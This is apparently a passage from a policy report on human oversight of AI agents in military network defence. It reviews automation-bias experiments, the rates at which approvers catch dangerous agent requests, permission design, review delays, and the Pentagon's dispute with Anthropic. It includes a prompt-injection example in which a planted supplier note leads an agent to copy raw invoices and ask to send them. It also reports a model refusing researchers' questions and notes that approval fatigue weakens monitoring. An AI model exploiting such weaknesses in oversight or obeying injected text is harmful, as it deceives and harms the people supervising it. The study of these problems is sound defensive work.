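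Carroll replies that the present system already accepts a lot of risk, because assessors rarely understand the software, the threats and the mission together. That is a good reason to distrust the checklists, but a weaker reason to skip the second official, who may be the only person who knows what else is on the network. Her proposal also covers only permission to run software, so unless the department changed its connection rules too, a system would still need DISA's separate authority to connect before joining the defence network.

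## Do human approvers catch the AI's mistakes?

An approval rule prevents harm only if the approver notices a bad request and refuses it. At the invented headquarters, the agent might specify the wrong planning server, or request a two-way link when the planners need only a one-way feed. The policy service would hold the request until the two officials had decided, but they could miss the mistake if they didn't read the request carefully.

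Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that it has already harmed bystanders as well as users. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an official approves the wrong server. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine missed it. If the headquarters' agent reads the logs and fails to report a strange transfer, the engineer who relies on its reports may never look for one.

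### Experiments in simulated cockpits

The idea comes from research on aircraft automation in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers took part. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

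The students steered with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown the error.

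Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. The aided students' advantage came entirely from the 88 events the aid handled correctly. On the 12 where it failed, they averaged about 5.6 correct responses, compared with about 11.8 for the unaided students. An AI that helps review connections could have the same effect, improving the average decision while letting through more of the rare bad links. One bad link could do more harm than many small improvements could offset.

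Professional experience doesn't stop people from missing automation's mistakes, although network staff usually have longer to decide than the few seconds given to students in joystick experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of modern computerised cockpits similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Signing an authorisation makes an official formally accountable, but that may not be enough to make them check the AI's work.

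Some of the pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. Anyone investigating a bad connection should therefore be wary of an official's recollection of what the screen showed, even if it is sincere.

### Experiments on national-security decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

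People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. If the same holds for network staff, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than error.

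Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

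This is the most encouraging result for military approvers. The researchers suggest that training may explain it but can't prove that. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The experiment didn't test omission errors, so it provides little evidence about staff who rely on an agent to monitor a link.

The cadets rejected correct recommendations about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%. On a network, rejecting good advice could be as dangerous as trusting bad advice, for example if an official dismissed an AI's correct warning that a new link would open a path to an ally's network.

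Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners doubt that anyone can yet reliably validate an agent's security. A label such as "fully tested" might make well-trained officials trust an agent more than they should.

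### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention.

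A high approval rate isn't enough to show whether human approvers catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

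To test whether human approvers catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

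Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. An engineer who would have to repair the network has a much stronger reason to read carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which would include changes to most firewalls on a defence network.

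The result is most relevant to an engineer or duty officer who approves an agent's firewall changes all day. An authorising official who signs for a new link sees fewer requests and has more to read about each. As a rough comparison, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests they think harder about plans than about single commands. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the figure doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

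None of these experiments tested trained network staff approving system connections. The participants identified aircraft, watched gauges or reviewed coding commands. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. The headquarters can't use these error rates to predict how its own officials would do, but the results are a good reason to measure how well those officials review requests before relying on their decisions.

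### Fewer requests

If people tire of approving requests, one remedy is to send them fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

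One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, and then faced an average of 10.9 requests.

Neither method made people stricter. Participants who saw every action approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 46.1% for those with the AI filter and 66.8% for those who had written rules. After adjustment, the group with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach in total than the group that saw every action.

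The AI filter does roughly what advocates of better-chosen requests want. Seven of its ten requests went beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 without it, but people still approved nearly half of them. An 18-action session is probably too short to tire people much, so fewer requests might help more over a long shift. Some approvals were also reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but did little harm.

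The rules did little partly because people avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the doubtful actions came back to them later. Where they chose "never", the system blocked the action without relying on anyone's attention. The headquarters' policy service does the same when it rejects unrestricted links between the networks. Running the agent in a sandbox also reduces the number of requests, because the agent needs less supervision where it can't reach anything important.

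### Showing what the link would expose

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the user has forbidden it.

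The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests of this sort, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
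| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further gain from a plain statement is less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated it as a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

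For the headquarters, the statement might read, "This change lets the planning server open connections to the fuel-records server, which it can't do now." An official could compare that with the original approval for a one-way feed. In the study, the facts came from a separate monitor that recorded what the agent did. At the headquarters, they could come from software that reads the firewall's settings, so the officials wouldn't depend on the agent's description.

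The remedy is weakest against indirect connections. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the plain statement and 7 of 30 with the log. An example would be a link from logistics to planning that also opens a path to an ally's network. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a diagram or a step-by-step account may work better, but they didn't test either.

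The statement can also be wrong. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in a separate test the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A confident but mistaken statement could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent. Hossain and colleagues want every claim to link to its evidence, and they recommend a study in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

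The volunteers also expected trouble more than network staff would, because half of the requests were malicious. An engineer who has approved 500 harmless firewall changes may read the 501st less carefully, even if the screen describes it clearly.

### A second reviewer

In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds on the flight task as students working alone. The experiment had 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone. A related NASA study found that pairs of professional pilots also had the problem, but it didn't include pilots working alone for comparison.

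Both students watched the same screen at the same time, so the second was not an independent reviewer. The second student, who acted as co-pilot, also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experiment is a warning about two officials reading the same AI-written summary together, but neither it nor any of the other experiments tested two separate reviews.

If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 80%, together they would catch 96%. Adding people can't make up for reviewers who rarely catch anything, and it helps less if they tend to miss the same things. To reduce shared mistakes, each official at the headquarters could work from their own network's records and decide before seeing the other's answer.

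In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers caught only six of those. Most of the protection from combining the two would therefore have come from the automated check. The result might be different with trained engineers, or with a check that made subtler mistakes.

Ordering Skitka's students to verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training. The training had no effect on omission errors, so the headquarters would need some other safeguard for an agent that monitors its links, such as having an engineer read a random sample of the raw logs.

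### Planted errors

The headquarters could mix false requests with the real ones, as Anthropic did, to see whether its officials refused them. Anthropic used the method to measure how well people reviewed commands, and each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment doesn't show whether people become more careful when they know that any request could be a test. They might, or they might learn to recognise the tests.

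Planted errors work better for frequent decisions than for rare ones. With one planted request a month, an official who missed one bad request in five would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12 in a year. An engineer who handled 50 firewall changes a day could see 12 planted requests in a few weeks without them standing out.

A planted request must also be harmless if someone approves it. Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw, so no dangerous command could run. At the headquarters, the policy service could keep a hidden list of the planted requests and refuse to carry them out even if both officials sign them.

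## What do the limits cost in speed?

When a reviewer reads each request carefully, the other requests wait longer. On a busy network, a request can spend much longer waiting for review than being reviewed.

### How long requests wait

Suppose a duty officer at the invented headquarters can handle 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes on average, and the agents there send 10. Requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer than five minutes, so a queue builds up even though the officer has some time to spare. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from request to decision as 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, of which the review itself takes five. If 11.5 requests arrive each hour, the average rises to 1/(12 − 11.5) hours, or two hours, and at 12 or more the queue keeps growing.

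The formula assumes that one reviewer works without a break and takes requests in order. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the 30-minute average would fall to 17.5 minutes. The formula gives a long-run average. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the average wait would take days of non-stop work to settle at two hours, so a shift that began with an empty queue would usually see shorter waits. Agents can lengthen waits by sending requests in bursts. If one sends 20 at once, the last waits about 100 minutes for a decision, even if nothing else arrives.

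Long waits are partly a staffing choice. A second officer sharing the busier queue would cut the average wait from two hours to about six and a half minutes. Removing a few routine requests, so that arrivals fall from 11.5 to 10, would also save an hour and a half on each of the rest.

But more careful review lengthens the wait. If a more detailed screen makes each review take 5.7 minutes instead of five, the officer handles 10.5 requests an hour, and with 10 requests arriving an hour, the wait rises from 30 minutes to two hours. An officer with a growing queue also has a reason to read each request less carefully.

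A new link needs two signatures. If each authorising official had a queue like the duty officer's, the average wait would be an hour if the second started only after the first had signed. It would be about 42 minutes if both started at once and worked separately, because the request would then wait only for the slower of the two.

### When asking first is worth the delay

Asking a person first makes sense when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of asking:

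c·p·L > D·t + r

On the left, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. On the right, D is the hourly cost of delay, t is the delay in hours, and r is the cost of the review. Two invented cases give opposite answers.

| | Opening a link | Isolating an infected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is wrong (p) | 1% | 5% |
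| Loss if it is wrong (L) | $5 million | $4,000 |
| Share of errors caught (c) | 60% | 60% |
| Hourly cost of delay (D) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Delay (t) | Half an hour | Half an hour |
| Cost of review (r) | $100 | $100 |
| **Loss prevented (c·p·L)** | **$30,000** | **$120** |
| **Cost of asking (D·t + r)** | **$1,100** | **$25,100** |

Both answers would hold even if the numbers were badly wrong. Review of the link would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 3% of errors, far below the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, or if the wait were 14 hours. Review would be worthwhile for the infected machine only if the reviewer decided in less than a second and a half.

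The loss from a bad link, L, is the hardest figure to estimate. The $5 million is close to the global average cost of a data breach, which IBM put at $4.99 million this year (Blake, 2026, *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*). Not every bad link leads to a breach. If one in ten did, L would be $500,000 and review would prevent an average loss of $3,000, which is still more than it costs. For a defence ministry, $5 million could also be far too low, since nobody can sensibly price a leaked war plan. An average also understates a loss too large for the organisation to ever recover from.

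The rule doesn't account for good requests that a reviewer wrongly refuses. Refusing to isolate an infected machine could be very harmful, which strengthens the case for acting at once.

False alarms matter more, because waiting costs little if the machine isn't infected. In the invented network, the monitoring tool flagged about 1,087 events a day, 92% of them harmless. If delay costs $50,000 an hour only for real infections, the average over all alarms is about $4,000 an hour, and asking first costs about $2,100. Review would prevent an average loss of 0.6 × 0.92 × $4,000, or about $2,200, which is slightly more than it would cost. But the headquarters would have to review about 45 alarms an hour, which would take at least four reviewers on duty day and night. It would do better to fix the monitoring tool before letting it cut any connections.

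### Permission to cut, but not to open

Pre-delegated authority removes the wait for approval, and the two cases show why it suits some decisions to cut a connection but very few decisions to open one. A wrong cut is usually easier to reverse than a wrong opening, so the loss is smaller. Waiting also does more harm before a cut, because an intruder can use every minute of the delay, whereas planners who wait half an hour for a new fuel data feed can use the telephone.

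The headquarters might therefore let its agent isolate up to ten logistics machines an hour, as long as none of them is on a list of essential machines and the agent alerts the duty officer each time. A person would decide when to reconnect them.

Under the rule, opening a link could also be urgent enough to justify skipping review. With the other figures unchanged, it would be if delay cost more than about $60,000 an hour. Staff can avoid most such cases by planning, testing and approving an emergency link beforehand and leaving it switched off. The officer on duty then only has to decide whether to turn it on.

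Cutting a connection is dangerous when a wrong cut could cause more than a small loss. In the second case, asking first becomes worthwhile once that loss exceeds about $837,000. Wrongly cutting off one office computer would cost far less than that, but cutting a fuel feed during an operation could cost more, as could cutting the link that carries a pressure alarm to a control room. Some cuts are also hard to undo. If the agent closes the link that technicians use to manage the firewall, someone has to travel to the site to restore it.

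Mistakes that each cost little can cost a lot together. Suppose the agent mistakes a software update for an attack and isolates all 400 logistics machines. At $4,000 per machine, the loss is $1.6 million, and probably more because the machines depend on each other. The limit of ten machines an hour is meant to prevent this.

Isolating a machine quickly can even help an intruder who is spying patiently. It alerts them that someone has noticed, while they may still control several other machines. Defenders might prefer to find every compromised machine first and isolate them all at once. An agent that acts on each alarm as it arrives can't do this unless its conditions for acting specify when to wait.

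### How fast attackers move

The half-hour wait is about as long as an intruder typically needs to get from the first computer to a second, an interval security companies call breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reported that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. The average was 84 minutes in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. Isolating the first computer achieves much less once the intruder has moved on, so the harm from delay may jump at that point instead of rising steadily as in D·t.

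Some attacks this year were faster still. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation that changed tactics 29 seconds after access controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. At that rate, an agent would issue about 750 commands if it took half an hour to act on a request to isolate it. In July, an agent completed an attack on a decoy system run by Amazon in under 13 minutes.

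These are mostly the fastest cases, and they come from companies that sell defences. CrowdStrike could watch the agents in the Argentine campaign and three others only because the attackers had left their tools exposed online, so more careful attackers may behave differently. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a slower intrusion in which the agents still did weeks of work in a day.

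The median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how soon damage follows. Kutscher attributes the fall largely to cooperation between the groups, as the first increasingly installs the second's software during the break-in. Google Cloud (2026) nevertheless tells public bodies that the fall makes human-speed triage, the sorting of alarms by urgency, obsolete.

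However, Kutscher also reports that the typical intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, and that the median in espionage cases was 122 days. Half an hour of review adds almost nothing to the exposure from a spy who has already been inside for four months. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

Approval may not be the slowest step even in a fast attack. Columbus reports that when AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, the institute took an average of 19 minutes to detect them. It then took 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more to contain the attack. A half-hour approval would have added less than 2% to the total time. The institute relies on volunteers who had to assemble in person, so a staffed defence centre should be much quicker. ReliaQuest, another security company,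 claims that its customers contain attacks in four minutes with AI and automation and in 16 hours without, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). If that is roughly right, most of the saving comes from automating the rest of the work, and an organisation that removed only the approval would still be slow.

Defensive changes that take longer to prepare have a different deadline. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that 88% of the attacks it saw on software flaws with a published working demonstration came within 48 hours of publication. A two-hour queue is short enough for a firewall change that blocks such attacks, but a weekly change board would usually be too late.

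### The Pentagon's case for speed

The strongest official statement in favour of speed is the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of 9 January, in which Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists authorisations to operate, testing and data sharing among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

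The strategy is about how fast the department adopts AI, where delays such as those in software authorisation last months or years. Attackers who move in minutes are a good reason to isolate machines quickly but a weak reason to approve new links quickly, since every new link gives them another route.

Yet the strategy does encourage new connections between systems. It calls for faster access to data across classification levels and for officials to accept each other's authorisations quickly. Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep two systems apart. The strategy sets no equivalent deadline for justifying a connection.

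In the terms of the approval rule, Hegseth asserts that D is very large but estimates neither D nor the losses on the other side. He orders monthly reports on how quickly the priority projects deploy AI, along with measures of usage and mission impact. He does not ask in the memo for a count of wrong actions, which an official would need to estimate p.

He also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. A new model may make different mistakes, so an error rate the headquarters measured on the old one might no longer apply. If testing an agent's authority to cut links took six weeks, the department could replace the model before the tests finished.

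### The case for restraint

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, testing methods and standards mature.

This conflicts with the Pentagon's strategy mainly over opening links. A new link that saves planners time improves efficiency, but a leak through it is irreversible. Isolating an infected machine contains a risk and staff can reverse it, so the agencies' priorities give some support to doing it fast. But the agencies still want a person to approve high-impact actions, which would include cutting an essential link.

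It is also unsettled whether AI favours attackers overall. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Two of the attackers' advantages he lists are that defenders have more bureaucracy and need reliability. Removing approvals reduces the bureaucracy, but makes the defence less reliable if an agent cuts the wrong links.

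### Approving the design instead of the action

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, July 2026), a paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, proposes that people decide what the AI may do when the system is designed, rather than at the moment of action. They would agree in advance on an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions the AI may take without asking and the equipment it must never touch, limits how long an automatic action can last unless a person renews it, and specifies what the system does if its sensors fail. The AI would have to stop and ask, or drop to a safer mode with less authority, if a time limit passes, its confidence falls too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders grows too large.

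The approval rule supports part of this. Slow, careful review makes sense for the envelope because nobody is under attack while it is being reviewed, so delay does little harm, and a mistake in it could affect thousands of actions. If the review costs $20,000 and the envelope then covers 1,000 cuts, the cost is $20 per cut, compared with $100 for reviewing each one separately. However, reviewers have to imagine situations that they would see directly if they reviewed each cut as it arose.

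The proposal handles both of the invented cases sensibly, because its permitted list would include isolating an ordinary machine but not opening a link. It works less well for cutting the link between the logistics and planning networks during an attack. The AI must ask before it affects an "external administrative domain", and the planning network has its own owner and authorising official. On a strict reading, the AI would have to wait when speed might protect the second network. The two officials could solve this by writing the automatic cut into the agreement for the link, and Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest such agreements between operators.

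The confidence threshold is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the AI itself may supply the number. An agent that mistakes a software update for an attack may still report 99% confidence. Before relying on the threshold, the headquarters would have to check how often the agent is right when it reports 99%. Limits such as a cap of ten machines an hour or a list of equipment the agent can't touch still apply when the agent is wrong, because they don't depend on its judgement. But the list has a gap, since the paper allows changes to safety-critical controls under "emergency authority" without defining who may invoke it.

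The need for speed is also less clear than Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest. Their main example is a power grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. The example is stylised, they offer no measurements, and they acknowledge that isolating a substation can itself disrupt neighbouring systems. The attacks that Columbus and CrowdStrike describe unfold over seconds or minutes, which is still too fast for a queue but leaves time for a simple check by another program.

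A system that follows a fixed rule can act without a person's approval, and just as fast as an AI that chooses among several responses. Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term "agentic" only for the second kind. At the headquarters, an AI could flag a suspicious machine and a short conventional program could isolate it, after checking that it wasn't on the essential list and that the hourly limit hadn't been reached. Letting the AI choose the response would help against an attacker who changes tactics every 29 seconds, but the headquarters would then have to test many more possible actions.

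## How do organisations avoid depending on one AI?

Single-point dependence means relying on one AI system or supplier whose loss would stop an essential function. The faster an AI does a job, the harder it becomes to do without. Once the invented headquarters has a program that isolates infected machines in seconds, it may no longer keep enough staff on duty to do the work by hand, so the work would stop if the program did.

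The headquarters could depend on its fuel agent in several ways. If only one company can supply and update the AI, the headquarters depends on that company, and a bankruptcy or contract dispute could disrupt the work. If staff have built their procedures around how one model behaves, including which requests it refuses, they depend on that model. If every AI at the headquarters runs behind one login page or in one data centre, the headquarters depends on that shared platform. And if the clerks who used to compile fuel figures by hand have forgotten how, the headquarters depends on having some AI, whoever sells it.

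These forms of dependence need different remedies. The US defence department lost a supplier in 2026, and most of its measures since then have concerned suppliers.

### How the Pentagon lost a supplier

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The defence department granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. At the start of 2026, Claude was the only model of its kind on the department's classified systems.

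By then the department and Anthropic were already arguing. During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, the department had asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a standard term in the department's AI contracts.

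On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. As the judge later remarked, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

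Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the defence department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March, and the next day the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all systems within 180 days.

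Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". The six months suggest that it couldn't switch to them quickly, although government procurement is slow even when nobody depends on the product. Other agencies seem not to have checked where they depended on Anthropic until after the order. On 2 March, three days after Trump's announcement, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

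### The arguments on each side

The department's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that the second claim referred to a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic had suggested that the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's two restrictions.

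If a commander has to telephone a company during a battle, that company has some authority over the battle. Thayer (2026) makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the department in court. He argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Lawfare questioned Hegseth's actions but accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude posed some worrying problems of supplier reliability.

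Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

The company also submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. By August the department had backed away from the claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company.

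An organisation that runs an AI on its own computers has some protection if the supplier withdraws, because the supplier can't switch off the copy already running there. The organisation loses support and future versions, but the harm builds over months, which gives it some time to find a replacement. An AI that runs on the supplier's computers gives no such protection.

### Two courts, two answers

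Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished it for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". The department could still choose another supplier, but couldn't impose the wider penalties.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority didn't require hostile intent. It concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model after deployment.

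Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused during an operation. According to the California ruling, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

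The rulings partly concern different kinds of dependence. Judge Lin looked mainly at whether Anthropic would sabotage its product, which is a question about the supplier. The appeals court gave more weight to what the model might do because of its training. It is reasonable to worry that a model will refuse a task in the middle of an operation, but that worry applies to every language model. At the May hearing, one of the judges who later ruled for the department called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description also fits the models that replaced it.

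For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the designation upheld in Washington remains in force, while the California injunction still blocks the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor.

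Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court still hadn't decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers such petitions generally unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most.

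The court has yet to decide, but a department spokesperson has confirmed that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The article puts the announcement eight months after the designation, though use may have ended before the announcement.

### More suppliers

On 1 May, about two months after the designation, the department announced its agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. It listed seven companies that morning: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection. Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

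Getting an AI into use takes much longer than signing an agreement, as GenAI.mil shows. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) published *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, but ChatGPT arrived almost two months later than that, on 31 August, along with Grok. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes ChatGPT's arrival to "months of security testing".

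GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Adding a second supplier took more than eight months, even with willing companies, an eager department and only unclassified data. An organisation that starts looking for a second supplier after losing the first could wait about as long.

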